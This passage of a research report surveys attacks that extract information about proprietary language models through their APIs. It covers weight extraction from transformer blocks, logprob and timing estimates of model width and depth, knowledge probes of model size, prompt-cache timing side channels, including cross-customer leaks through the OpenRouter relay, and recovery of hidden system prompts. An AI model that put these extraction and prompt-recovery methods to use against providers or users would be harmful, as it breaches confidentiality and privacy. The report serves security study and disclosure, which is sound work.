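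Researchers have also begun to make progress on recovering attention weights. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) dealt with a single attention head, one of several that usually work in parallel in each layer. The paper says its simplified setting has no immediate implications. In August, *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to several heads at once.

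In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (3 December 2026), Zheng, Chen and Dong reported recovering a complete transformer block (what this report has called a layer), including its attention, normalisation, residual connections and feed-forward network. All 72 of their test runs succeeded. The largest block had 1,049,088 weights and took 268,088 queries in most number formats, or about one query for every four weights. This is possible because each answer contains 256 numbers.

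Their result also weakens the argument that recovering weights requires high-precision arithmetic. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), published a month earlier, describes the polynomial-time attacks on ReLU networks as dependent on such arithmetic, typically 64-bit. Zheng and colleagues also tested blocks that ran in 16-bit formats, and the outputs of their copies differed from those of the originals by at most 0.82%.

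The remaining obstacles are the discrete input and the scale. Zheng and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture and can feed in any list of numbers as a "token". Hasan and Vassilev also assume direct access to the part under attack. A customer of a language model, however, can only choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Many of these methods depend on changing the input by a tiny amount, which the customer can't do by swapping one token for another.

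The customer also can't see the output of a single block, only the result after dozens of layers and the output projection. Lin, Ma and colleagues attacked several layers at once in November 2026, but Zheng and colleagues explain that the target models were small and synthetic, and that the attacker received the final internal vector for every token, computed in very high precision. An ordinary API does not return these vectors.

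LLaMA 65B has about 60,000 times as many weights as the largest block that Zheng and colleagues recovered. Their blocks also had random weights, and trained weights could be easier or harder to recover. They list coupled blocks, information about word order and trained language models as future work. Researchers can now recover a realistic transformer block in the laboratory, which was reasonable to doubt two years ago, but nobody has shown how to do so with the inputs and outputs of a commercial API.

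### The largest network recovered so far

The answer depends on what the attacker is allowed to see.

| Work | Target | What the attacker recovered | Help beyond an ordinary API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | ReLU digit classifier | About 100,000 weights | Continuous inputs, high-precision outputs |
| Shamir and colleagues | ReLU image classifier, over a million weights | The sign of each neuron | The neurons' weights up to sign and scale |
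| Zheng and colleagues | One synthetic transformer block | 1,049,088 weights, in equivalent form | Continuous inputs, the block's own output, known architecture |
| Li and colleagues | Pythia-70m and GPT-2 | Close approximations of the weights | Shuffled values from inside the model |

The block of 1,049,088 weights is the largest that any published attack covered here has fully recovered using only chosen inputs and the target's outputs. Shamir and colleagues used a slightly larger classifier but demonstrated only one step of the extraction on it.

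The last row of the table concerns real, trained language models that are also much bigger. Pythia-70m has about 70 million weights, and the smallest GPT-2 has more than 100 million. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, studied secure inference, a family of protocols that let a customer use a model without showing the server any text or seeing the weights. The nonlinear steps are slow to compute under encryption, so some designs reveal the intermediate values to the customer in shuffled order. Li and colleagues undid the shuffling and recovered the weights with about $1 worth of queries.

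A normal API doesn't return intermediate values, so this is no evidence that it would leak its model's weights. It does show that much of the protection comes from hiding those values, because an attacker who can see each layer's inputs and outputs can recover the weights with little effort, even in a model with many layers. Physical access to the hardware can also reveal such information, and *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* examines how far power measurements can be used to recover weights.

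### Would quantised weights settle the coordinates?

Knowing that a model is quantised could make the 2024 result more complete, though it would not reach another layer. Companies often store large models with only 4 or 8 bits per weight, so each stored weight can take only 16 or 256 values. The proof that nobody can tell **W** from **WG** assumes that the weights can be any real numbers. An observer who knows that the true weights come from a short list of values can rule out almost every choice of **G**, because the resulting matrix would contain values that aren't on the list. Carlini and colleagues suggest that this could, in principle, allow an observer to recover the real matrix almost exactly.

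In the toy example from the previous section, **W** and **W′** both consist of whole numbers, so knowing that the weights are whole numbers doesn't help tell them apart. If the only allowed values are −1, 0 and 1, **W′** is ruled out because it contains a 2. Swapping the two columns of **W**, or reversing the signs in one of them, still gives a permitted matrix, but this ambiguity is harmless because it only relabels the internal coordinates.

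Carlini and colleagues point out that finding the right matrix is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and that similar problems are the basis of a class of encryption systems. But NP-hardness only describes the worst case. Cryptographers deliberately generate instances they believe to be hard, whereas a language model's weights come from training, which isn't designed to make the problem hard. The matrix may have regularities that make the search easier, or the search may be as hard as the worst case at a width of several thousand. Carlini and colleagues leave this question open. Someone who solved the problem would know the last layer exactly, but would still have to get past the first nonlinearity below it to recover earlier layers.

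## What can still be inferred now that APIs show less?

After the fixes of March 2024, customers could still get some token probabilities but had less control over which ones. Providers have since restricted access further, and by late 2026 customers of the strongest commercial models mostly couldn't get any. Cheaper and older models are often less restricted, so a company's exposure varies from model to model.

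### What customers could see in late 2026

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* still listed the two features that made the 2024 method possible: logit bias, and logprobs for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. If the model chose a token outside the top 20, the API returned the placeholder −9999 instead of the real logprob. According to the page, support varied by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which write hidden reasoning before they answer.

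OpenAI's strongest models no longer return logprobs. As of 25 November, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* told developers to remove logprobs and temperature from their requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. On 22 November, OpenAI's guide to reasoning models listed the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as rejecting it too, so they presumably return no logprobs either. *Using GPT-6* doesn't mention logit bias, so it is unclear whether these models accept it. Developers had met the same restriction on logprobs earlier in the year. One of them quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*.

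Google withdrew logprobs from some newer Gemini models within a year of announcing the feature, according to developers. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, as a way to see why Gemini chose one word over another. Developers could request between 1 and 20 candidates per token, according to the documentation of LangChain, a software library. By April 2026, a developer in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* was getting an error from two Gemini 3 models that had returned logprobs until that day. In June, another thread, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reported that Google's newer interface left out the logprob fields. By August, J_Kvt had found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned logprobs while two newer models didn't. These reports aren't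 official documentation, but they agree with each other, and one quotes Google's own error message.

Anthropic offers the least information and control. In September 2026, its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documentation, which covers an interface for software written for OpenAI's API, listed logprobs and logit bias as "ignored". Customers also can't change the temperature of Claude 4.7 and later models, because the interface caps values above 1 at 1 and rejects values below 1.

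| Models | Logprobs | As of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Up to 20 per position, with reasoning off | November 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | November 2026 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | August 2026 |
| Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | None | August 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | None | September 2026 |

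Ellis and colleagues (July 2026) write that most commercial providers now offer an API that returns only the logprob of each output token. OpenAI's documentation doesn't quite fit that description, since some of its models return more and its best ones return no logprobs. Such an API is still worth studying because one logprob per token is the least an API can return if it returns any.

### One probability at a time

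Ellis and colleagues' method, NightVision, has two parts. The first uses the low-rank pattern behind the 2024 results. That pattern remains even if the observer never sees some of the tokens.

The toy model from earlier, with four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2, shows why. Suppose its second token never appears in an answer. The scores of the remaining tokens for the three prompts are (1, 3, −1), (3, 4, 2) and (4, 7, 1). In each case the last two scores add up to twice the first (3 − 1 = 2, 4 + 2 = 6 and 7 + 1 = 8). Only two of the three scores can vary freely, so the observer can still tell that the hidden dimension is 2. An observer who could see only two of the tokens would find no such pattern, because two scores can take any values when the hidden dimension is 2.

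An observer needs logprobs for the same set of tokens under many different prompts, and that set must be larger than the model's hidden dimension. If the hidden dimension is 4,096, the observer needs logprobs for more than 4,096 tokens for every prompt.

Without logit bias, customers have to wait for the model to produce each token by chance. This is like filling a sticker album from sealed packets, where the last few stickers take far longer to find than the first, except that customers have to fill thousands of albums with the same stickers. Ellis and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case where all tokens are equally likely, the number of requests needed grows roughly with vocabulary size times the number of prompts, and slightly faster as prompts are added.

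The result is also less clear than in 2024, when the data dropped sharply at the hidden dimension. NightVision's data decline gradually, so it has to estimate where the real signal gives way to rounding errors. It then rounds the estimate to a width that developers usually choose. An "exact" result therefore means that the estimate rounded to the correct width on a fairly coarse scale.

### Depth from delay

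The second part of NightVision uses the time to first token. On very long prompts, attention causes most of this delay. The time attention takes in each layer grows with both the hidden dimension and the prompt's length, and every extra layer adds the same amount. For a prompt of a given length, the delay therefore depends on the number of layers multiplied by the hidden dimension.

The delay alone can't determine both the number of layers and the width (hidden dimension). A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 should take about as long as one with 64 layers and a width of 2,048, because layers times width is 131,072 in both cases. NightVision uses its estimate of the width to distinguish between such models.

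Ellis and colleagues derive a parameter count from this by assuming that the model has the same general design as Meta's Llama models. The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of the width, so the wider of the two models above would have about twice as many weights across its layers as the deeper one, even though their delays are equal.

### How close the estimates came

Ellis and colleagues developed NightVision on seven open models and then tested it on 32 others, ranging from 135 million to 30 billion parameters. They ran all of them on their own machines.

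The estimates of hidden dimension were off by 23% on average. For a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, that would mean an estimate of about 3,150 or 5,040. Twelve of the 32 estimates were within 10%, including four that were exact. The largest errors, between 49% and 64%, were on conventional (dense) models from the Llama, Granite and Qwen families.

The researchers suspect they didn't collect enough data for the hardest cases. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has a width of 4,096, but NightVision's search range ended at 3,077 even with their largest budget. With too little data, the method can only give a lower bound.

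Mixture-of-experts models had an average error of just 9%. Ellis and colleagues suggest that this is because each token passes through only a few experts. A simpler possible explanation is that these models were narrow, since the method needs less data for narrow models. Only six of the 32 models were of this type, and none of the six was wider than 2,048.

The paper reports an average error of about 53% for depth and parameter count on models with at least 3 billion parameters, assuming the observer already knows the true hidden dimension. The abstract omits this condition. When the researchers used their own estimates throughout, average errors on the larger models were about 40% for hidden dimension, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count.

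Oddly, the depth estimates were more accurate on average with an estimated width than with the real one. The two averages probably cover different sets of models, which the paper describes inconsistently. Some individual results were good. For Qwen2.5-7B, the depth estimate was off by about 16% (four to five of its 28 layers) and the parameter count by 14%. For models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, errors often exceeded 100% because attention no longer dominated the delay.

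For the parameter counts, the researchers also took some of a model's internal proportions from its published configuration, where one was available, and used typical Llama values only for the rest. Someone studying a secret model would have to use typical values throughout.

### What it would cost

A typical run needed about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. The largest runs used about 800 billion tokens, or $800,000. Almost all of the tokens are used to infer the hidden dimension, since the timing measurements take only 10 million, or $10.

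Frontier models cost more than that. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page listed $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A typical run of the method would cost $4 million even if OpenAI charged the input price for every token. The model also doesn't return the logprobs the method needs.

The number of requests may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. The largest runs averaged about 40 tokens per request, which implies around 10 billion requests for a typical run. At 1,000 requests a second, these would take nearly four months, giving the provider plenty of time to notice.

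The repairs made the information far more expensive to obtain and much less precise. Ellis and colleagues calculate that NightVision costs 12 to 190 times as much as the 2024 method, with a median of about 50. These figures understate the difference, because they include NightVision's costs only up to the point where its estimate came within 30% of the truth, and only for the 23 test configurations that got that close. The 2024 method was exact and never cost more than $800 per OpenAI model.

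### Would it work on a commercial service?

Nobody has shown that the timing method used by Ellis and colleagues would work on a commercial service. They measured response times by sending one request at a time to servers they controlled. A commercial service handles many customers' requests together, on hardware the customers can't see, and its response times depend on how busy it is.

The timing method also needs calibration measurements from other models of known depth, because the observer has to know how long a layer takes on similar hardware to convert a delay into a number of layers. When the researchers transferred their calibration between two types of Nvidia chip, the A100 and the H200, the average error stayed at about 50%. That is encouraging, but they could run several models on both chips, which customers of a company that serves only its own secret models can't do.

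Some model families don't fit the general pattern at all. Qwen3.5 replaces attention in some of its layers with an operation whose computation grows in proportion to the prompt's length instead of its square. Those layers add little to the delay on long prompts, so the model appears to have fewer layers than it does. GPT-style models with an older type of feed-forward network fit less well than Llama-style ones. An outsider would therefore need to know roughly what kind of model they were timing, and companies often keep that secret too.

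Reasoning also makes depth harder to infer. The researchers turned it off wherever a model allowed, so that each token came directly from the model's response to the prompt, but OpenAI's strongest models don't allow this. Any hidden text those models write delays the first visible token, and the length of that text is unrelated to the model's depth.

NightVision is also mismatched with OpenAI's more open models. It depends on logprobs for thousands of different tokens per prompt, most of them unlikely. But according to OpenAI's reference page, the API returns only a placeholder for a chosen token outside the top 20. If the service behaves as documented, the method as published would collect mostly placeholders.

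It is also unclear how well the method works on larger models. The widest model tested had a hidden dimension of 4,096, while the largest LLaMA model of 2023 already had 8,192. Wider models need more data, and NightVision already had too little for some of the models with 4,096. The paper lists mixture-of-experts deployments and varied serving environments as untested for timing. Its main result is that even an API that returns only one logprob per token reveals information about the model's width. This evidence falls well short of showing that outsiders can measure current frontier models this way.

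### Estimating size from what a model knows

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) developed the obscure-facts technique mentioned earlier, which needs neither logprobs nor timing. Unlike the answer to a sum, the year a small museum was founded can't be worked out, so a model that knows it must have stored it in its weights. Even if the year must fall within a particular 500-year period, storing it takes about 9 bits, because nine yes-or-no choices can distinguish 512 possibilities. Li cites earlier research suggesting that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

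Li had noticed the effect by asking successive models about a hacking contest run by a student group at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but gave made-up names for its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from a single year.

The full test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, and Li used the 1,311 that passed checks for ambiguity. Many ask when an institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li first put the questions to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Each doubling of the parameter count raised the share of correct answers by roughly the same number of percentage points.

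To check the method, Li left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the others. Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, 72% within a factor of 2, and 86% within a factor of 3. For a model of unknown size, Li gives a 90% range of about a factor of 3 in either direction. For a central estimate of 300 billion parameters, that range would be about 100 billion to 900 billion.

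This is a wide range, but the method compares well with NightVision. Its median error is close to NightVision's average error for parameter count, and it needs about 1,300 questions instead of billions of requests. Li also tested it on models more than 50 times larger than any in the NightVision study. It can't estimate hidden dimension or depth, but it is more practical for someone who only wants to know roughly how big a secret model is.

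The difference is greatest for mixture-of-experts models. Li found that their factual knowledge tracks the total number of parameters better than the number active for each token (*R*² of 0.67 against 0.41, where 1 is a perfect fit). This makes sense because a fact can be stored in an expert that most tokens never pass through. NightVision's formula for parameter count assumes a dense model, so it would tend to miss most of the experts.

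Small models now match much larger ones from a few years ago on reasoning benchmarks, but Li found no clear sign of the same trend in factual knowledge across 100 open models with known release dates. If newer models did store facts more efficiently, a small new model could be mistaken for a large old one. Li's result makes it more reasonable to apply one calibration to models of different ages.

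Refusals are harder to deal with. A cautious model may decline to answer a question about a little-known person even if it has stored the answer, and Li reports that this can lower a score by tens of percentage points. The estimates for heavily safety-trained models are therefore only lower bounds. Training data also affects the score, since a model can't recall a fact that wasn't in it, so Li describes the results for commercial models as "effective" capacity rather than parameter counts.

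Li published such estimates for 97 proprietary models. Several of these models may be larger than the largest open model used for calibration, and nobody has checked the method on models that large. OpenAI confirmed the hidden dimensions in 2024, but no company has confirmed any of Li's figures.

### Speed and price

When a provider doesn't disclose a model's size, analysts usually estimate it from the API's speed and price, along with assumptions about the provider's hardware. On the same hardware, a model with more active parameters needs more computation to produce each token, so it tends to be slower and more expensive to run.

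Li puts the uncertainty of this approach at a factor of 2 or more, which is narrower than the factor of 3 for the knowledge test. The main problem is that much of a model's speed depends on how the provider runs it, including the generation of chips, how many requests are processed together, and how many bits are used to store each weight. An observer who didn't know that a provider had moved to chips twice as fast might conclude that the model had shrunk by half.

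A model's speed is only loosely tied to its size. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra at a standard speed and in two faster versions, Fast and Ultrafast, so an analyst who relied on speed alone could estimate three different sizes for the same model. Prices are no more reliable, because a company can set them to win customers or recover research costs.

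## What do prompt caches reveal?

A model API usually responds faster when its prompt cache already holds the keys and values for the prompt's opening, so an unusually fast response suggests that somebody has sent the same opening before.

Reuse works only from the beginning of a prompt, because in the models behind chatbots each token draws on the tokens before it, not those after it. For example, the model computes the same keys and values for the first four words of "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France was", so after the first prompt it only has to process the last word of the second. If the second prompt began with "A" instead of "The", every later word would draw on a different first word, and the model would have to process the whole prompt.

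*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the time saved by caching for a model with 7 billion parameters on an Nvidia A100. Processing a new token takes about 0.045 milliseconds at best. Loading a token's stored results takes about 0.00035 milliseconds, because the chip reads half a megabyte from memory instead of doing 14 billion calculations. The difference for one token is tiny, but for a shared opening of 4,000 tokens, processing takes about 180 milliseconds and loading about 1.4, a difference a customer can detect over the internet.

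Caching also makes prompts cheaper, so providers have good reason to keep it. OpenAI charges a tenth of its normal input price for reused tokens on most of its recent models, and a twentieth on GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Who shares the cache

How much a fast answer reveals depends on who shares the cache. Suppose a lawyer sends a long draft contract to a model, and an outsider who has a copy sends it too. If the provider shares its cache globally, among all customers, the outsider's answer arrives early and reveals that somebody is working on the contract. With per-organisation sharing, only the lawyer's colleagues could notice. With per-user sharing, only the lawyer gets a faster answer, so the timing reveals nothing to anyone else.

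Per-organisation cache sharing protects people only if everyone behind the account trusts each other. Many apps send all their users' text through one developer account, so the provider treats what may be thousands of strangers as a single organisation.

To demonstrate the problem, Song and colleagues built a document summariser on the API of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. They played both the victim and the attacker, who were ordinary users of the app. The attacker had copies of 200 documents, each roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, and tried to infer from response times which ones the victim had uploaded. The attacker was right 89% of the time on average, with a false positive rate of 5%. Both users followed the app's normal procedure, and the app followed DeepSeek's guidelines.

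OpenAI now tells developers that they can give each of their customers a separate cache key, partly to prevent what it calls "cache-hit probing".

### An audit of 17 providers

Customers usually couldn't tell which level of sharing a provider used. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test to find out, based on two sets of response times from each service. One set came from prompts that would be cached if the service had a cache, because an account had just sent matching text. The other came from new random prompts, which couldn't already be cached. Without a cache, both sets should follow the same distribution.

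The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether response times for possibly cached prompts and new prompts follow different distributions. If 90% of the possibly cached prompts get an answer within 0.4 seconds but only 15% of the new ones do, the gap at 0.4 seconds is 75 percentage points. The test finds the largest such gap at any response time and calculates how often chance alone would produce one at least that large if the distributions were the same.

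Gu and colleagues reported caching only if this probability was below 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million. At that threshold, a hundred tests would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false alarm. Such a strict threshold makes sense for an audit that publicly names companies, but it can leave weak signals unreported, so a negative result doesn't prove that a provider has no cache.

To find out how widely a cache was shared, the researchers varied which account sent the first prompts. A cache is private if a user's prompts speed up only that user's later requests, and global if they also speed up requests from an unrelated organisation.

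In autumn 2024, the audit detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. Seven of the eight, including OpenAI, shared a cache among all users. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers, and at least five then made changes.

Song and colleagues surveyed 11 services on 29 August 2024 and found signs of caching at seven, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek. They sent identical requests repeatedly and checked whether later answers came faster. A speedup shows that a service reuses earlier work, but not whether one user's requests speed up another's, so the survey is weaker evidence of a privacy problem than the audit. By late December, the timing difference at OpenAI was no longer stable, although the API still reported that it was reusing cached prompts.

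Few large providers still share caches among all their users. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that commercial APIs now limit each cache to an organisation, workspace or account, and that Fireworks, which hosts open models, gives timing attacks as its reason for doing so.

### The architecture of an embedding model

The audit also exposed a fact about text-embedding-3-small, an embedding model that OpenAI sold access to without disclosing its architecture. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, which software can compare with the numbers for other texts to find similar ones.

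Transformers that produce embeddings come in two main types. In a decoder-only transformer, the type used in chatbots, the results for each token don't depend on later tokens, so if someone changes the last word of a prompt, the model can reuse its results for everything before the change. An encoder has to recompute nearly everything, because its results for each token depend on the whole text.

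Gu and colleagues found that text-embedding-3-small responded faster when a prompt shared only its beginning with an earlier one. An encoder couldn't have reused the computation from the earlier prompt, so they concluded that the model is decoder-only, which was not public knowledge.

The conclusion depends on the model being a transformer, because a recurrent network, an older design that reads text from left to right, could also save its state after a shared beginning. OpenAI is very unlikely to have used a recurrent network here, so this assumption is much safer than most of those behind the size estimates in the previous section. But the finding is also much more modest, since it identifies only the general type of model, not its width, depth or weights.

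Separating customers' caches doesn't stop this kind of leak, because anyone can send two prompts from the same account and see whether the first speeds up the second.

### Confirming a text is easier than reading one

In the contract example, the outsider already had the text and learned only that somebody else was using it. Even that can matter, because the financial statements an investment firm uses might reveal which company it wants to buy. But an observer who could read unknown prompts would learn far more.

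In principle, a cache that matches the beginnings of prompts could let an observer guess a prompt one piece at a time. A secret phrase of eight words, each chosen from four known possibilities, could be any of 4⁸ = 65,536 phrases. Someone who could check each word separately would need at most 4 × 8 = 32 guesses to find it.

Song and colleagues tried this on a chatbot that they ran on their own server and accessed over a local network. The chatbot ran an open Llama model with 70 billion parameters on SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models. They took 200 secret system prompts from a public collection of more than 350,000 synthetic ones. A second language model, trained on the rest of the collection, guessed likely next tokens, and response times showed which guesses were right.

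They report a success rate of 89% and an average of about 111 queries per recovered token. (An earlier version of the paper gave more than 200, the figure Gu and colleagues cite.) The 89% measures how accurately the method recovered tokens, not the share of prompts it recovered. For the 100 prompts on which it did best, it recovered fewer than 12 tokens on average. The best single result was 81 tokens, about a paragraph. The method usually stopped because the second model ran out of good guesses. That model's training data also closely resembled the secret prompts, but would often not resemble a real company's system prompt.

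Gu and colleagues considered the same approach for commercial APIs but couldn't recover prompts in practice. One token changes the response time very little, so an observer has to time the same guess repeatedly to detect the difference. But the first measurement can put the guess itself into the cache, which makes later responses fast even if the guess is wrong.

Song and colleagues' classifier was much more accurate when they repeated their measurements. Going from one measurement per token to ten raised the share of correct tokens it recognised from 88% to 99% and cut the share of wrong tokens it accepted from 10% to 0.3%. They could repeat measurements because they could clear their server's cache between attempts. For ethical reasons, they didn't try to force entries out of a commercial provider's cache, and OpenAI offers customers no way to clear one manually.

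Timing noise is also much worse on a real service. Song and colleagues estimate that one extra token adds about 0.45 milliseconds on their 70-billion-parameter model. Commercial APIs commonly take 400 milliseconds or more to start answering, and that time varies with traffic and network conditions.

A stranger's message is also a harder target than a system prompt. In the laboratory, the researchers could make the chatbot reload its system prompt whenever the cache had dropped it. An observer can't make a stranger resend a message, which may disappear from the cache within minutes and never return.

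The two papers are compatible because Song and colleagues showed that timing can reveal unknown text under favourable conditions, while Gu and colleagues found that those conditions didn't hold on the APIs they tested. The signal is thousands of times larger for long documents that the observer already has, which is why the DeepSeek experiment worked over the internet.

Some services also use a semantic cache, which stores whole answers and returns one when a new question means roughly the same as an old one. A stored answer arrives in milliseconds and a new one can take seconds, so the difference is easy to see. An observer doesn't need to know the exact wording of the earlier question. Song and colleagues tested this with made-up healthcare requests on their own chatbot, using an open-source caching program called GPTCache. They tried to detect whether someone had asked about a particular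 person with a particular illness. They detected 81.4% of the matching requests with one attempt and 95.4% with five, with average false positive rates of about 5%.

### How a middleman undid the separation

OpenRouter is a gateway that sells access to many companies' models through one account. It normally passes its customers' requests to the model providers under its own credentials. A provider that separates caches by organisation therefore treats all these customers as one organisation.

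*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested whether this let OpenRouter's customers detect each other's prompts. Between 12 November and 8 December 2025, Fahey tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, taking 250 pairs of measurements for each setup. Fahey owned both of the customer accounts and used random strings of letters as prompts, so nobody else would have put the same text in the cache.

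Fahey used two signals. The first was response time, with the same 10⁻⁸ threshold as in the 2024 audit. The second was the number of input tokens read from the cache, which some services report with each answer so that customers can check their bills. Network noise does not affect this number.

| Provider | Two accounts, used directly | Two OpenRouter accounts, OpenRouter's credentials | Two OpenRouter accounts, each with its own provider key |
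|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Cached tokens reported in 100% of tests | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Cached tokens reported in 4.8% of tests | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Clear timing difference | No sharing detected |

The last column shows that the cache sharing came from the common credentials. Those requests also went through OpenRouter, but each customer had a separate key, so the providers could tell the customers apart.

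Of the three positive results, Groq's is the clearest. At Fireworks, answers to cached prompts began after 0.386 seconds on average, compared with 0.428 for new ones, a small difference that chance would almost never produce. OpenAI's 4.8% is about 12 of the 250 tests, well short of the 50% that Fahey had set as the standard for detecting caching from token counts. It is still evidence of sharing, because a random string would not otherwise be in the cache already. OpenAI's caches sit on individual machines, so a second request finds the stored prompt only if it reaches the right machine, which may help explain the low rate.

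One of the control tests shows why a tiny probability isn't enough by itself to establish caching. When Fahey used Groq directly from a single account, cached prompts took 0.766 seconds on average and new ones took 0.460. The difference passed the 10⁻⁸ threshold, but caching can't explain why cached prompts were slower. The test detects any difference between two sets of times, whatever the cause. For Groq, the token counts are therefore much better evidence than the timing.

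*CacheProbe* also misdescribes the earlier audit. It explains how someone might reconstruct a prompt token by token, then credits Gu and colleagues with showing "its feasibility across major providers". They had shown that caching and cache sharing were detectable, and reported that they could not recover prompts in practice. Fahey's experiments show that one OpenRouter customer could confirm that another had sent a prompt beginning with text the first already knew, but they don't recover any unknown text either.

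### Has OpenRouter changed anything?

Fahey first contacted OpenRouter on 14 November 2025 and sent a draft of the paper in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but didn't reply after Fahey gave it access.

*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on one route through OpenRouter in the summer of 2026 and found that accounts still shared a cache. The second account read the first account's cached prompt in all five trials when both used OpenRouter's own credentials, but in none when they used separate provider keys.

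The researchers also looked at 28 of the most-used closed chat models on OpenRouter, chosen by token volume in the week to 1 August. Twelve had at least one route on which a customer could detect another's cached prompt, and these accounted for about a third of the token volume of all 28. One model showed no sharing on the route tested, 11 gave inconclusive results, and the other four weren't tested. Because the researchers used only one pair of accounts, the results are better evidence that the problem is common than of how many requests it affects.

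OpenRouter's public documentation doesn't describe a fix. *Prompt Caching* explains how the service sends a customer's requests back to the same provider to get more use out of the cache, but doesn't mention separating customers from each other. OpenRouter also has its own response cache, which returns a saved answer only if an identical request comes from the same API key (*Response Caching*). This keeps customers apart in OpenRouter's cache but doesn't affect the providers' caches.

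In *Is Implicit Caching Prompt Retention?*, a post on OpenRouter's blog, Clark (2025) argues that caching doesn't count as keeping customers' data, because providers briefly store numerical data that would be hard to turn back into text. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that someone could read the stored data, but it doesn't address shared caches, where a customer can learn something from a match alone.

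A relay can't easily solve the problem by opening more accounts. Sun and colleagues explain that OpenAI separates caches by organisation and creates additional organisations only on request. Anthropic separates them by workspace but allows at most 100 workspaces per organisation. OpenRouter reports 10 million users. Any relay with more customers than separate caches has to make some customers share a cache, unless the provider divides caches more finely or customers use their own keys.

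Sun and colleagues found the same problem beyond OpenRouter, in all five open-source relay programs they examined. By default, none of the programs tied each customer to a separate provider credential, and when two customers shared a credential, one could detect the other's cached prompts. This worked with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but with Anthropic's only for requests with caching switched on.

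*KeyPooling* also reports a small success at recovering unknown words. On a commercial relay, the researchers hid a sequence of eight words after a known text, with four known possibilities for each word, as in the earlier example, and identified all eight correctly. They used the reported count of cached tokens instead of response times, which removed the noise that had made Gu and colleagues' attempt fail, and corrected for the effect of their own guesses on the cache. When they repeated the procedure without the hidden sequence, the signal disappeared.

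The experiment took 258 requests, including the controls. With a list of 2,048 possible words instead of four, the same procedure would need 98,370 requests for eight words. In two attempts with eight possibilities per word, the researchers couldn't complete the sequence because the relay handled requests inconsistently. They found no stable commercial setting in which they could extract arbitrary text.

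Cached prompts are much easier to guess when a service reports matches in small units. Of 11 versions of xAI's Grok model on one relay, only one consistently counted cached tokens individually, while others counted in blocks of 128 or gave irregular results. Starting with GPT-5.6, OpenAI's models by default reuse a saved prompt only up to the end of a complete message. If the service works as documented, someone guessing another person's message word by word would get no confirmation until the whole message was right.

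## Can a hidden system prompt be recovered from a model's outputs?

Researchers can often recover the gist of a hidden system prompt from a model's answers, but rarely its exact wording. Working backwards from a model's output to the prompt that produced it is called language model inversion. Unlike the shared caches described above, which mostly confirm guesses, inversion doesn't need a guess at the prompt to start from.

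### How a prompt shows up in the probabilities

A model's next-token probabilities depend on the whole prompt, including any hidden instructions. Changing those instructions therefore shifts the probabilities of thousands of tokens, most of which never appear in the output.

Suppose two apps run on the same model. One has the hidden instruction "You are a geography tutor" and the other "You are a travel agent". A user asks both for the capital of France, and the probabilities for the first token of the answer look like this (the numbers are invented):

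| First token | Geography tutor | Travel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 90% | 90% |
| Europe | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Flights | 0.001% | 0.4% |

Both apps nearly always answer "Paris", so a single answer reveals almost nothing about the instruction behind it. The probabilities reveal it immediately, because "Flights" is 400 times as likely from the travel agent as from the other app. A user who saw only text would have to ask the travel agent about 250 times, on average, to get an answer that began with that word.

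To test whether real models behave like this, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. By a standard measure that gives most weight to the most likely tokens, the effect of the swap could disappear later in the text. But the stored probabilities still differed in many of their binary digits, largely because of changes among the unlikely tokens.

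This shows that the probabilities depend on earlier words, but not that anyone can work out what those words were. Almost any change to the input of a long calculation will alter the last digits of the result. The researchers therefore had to test whether they could recover the words from these differences.

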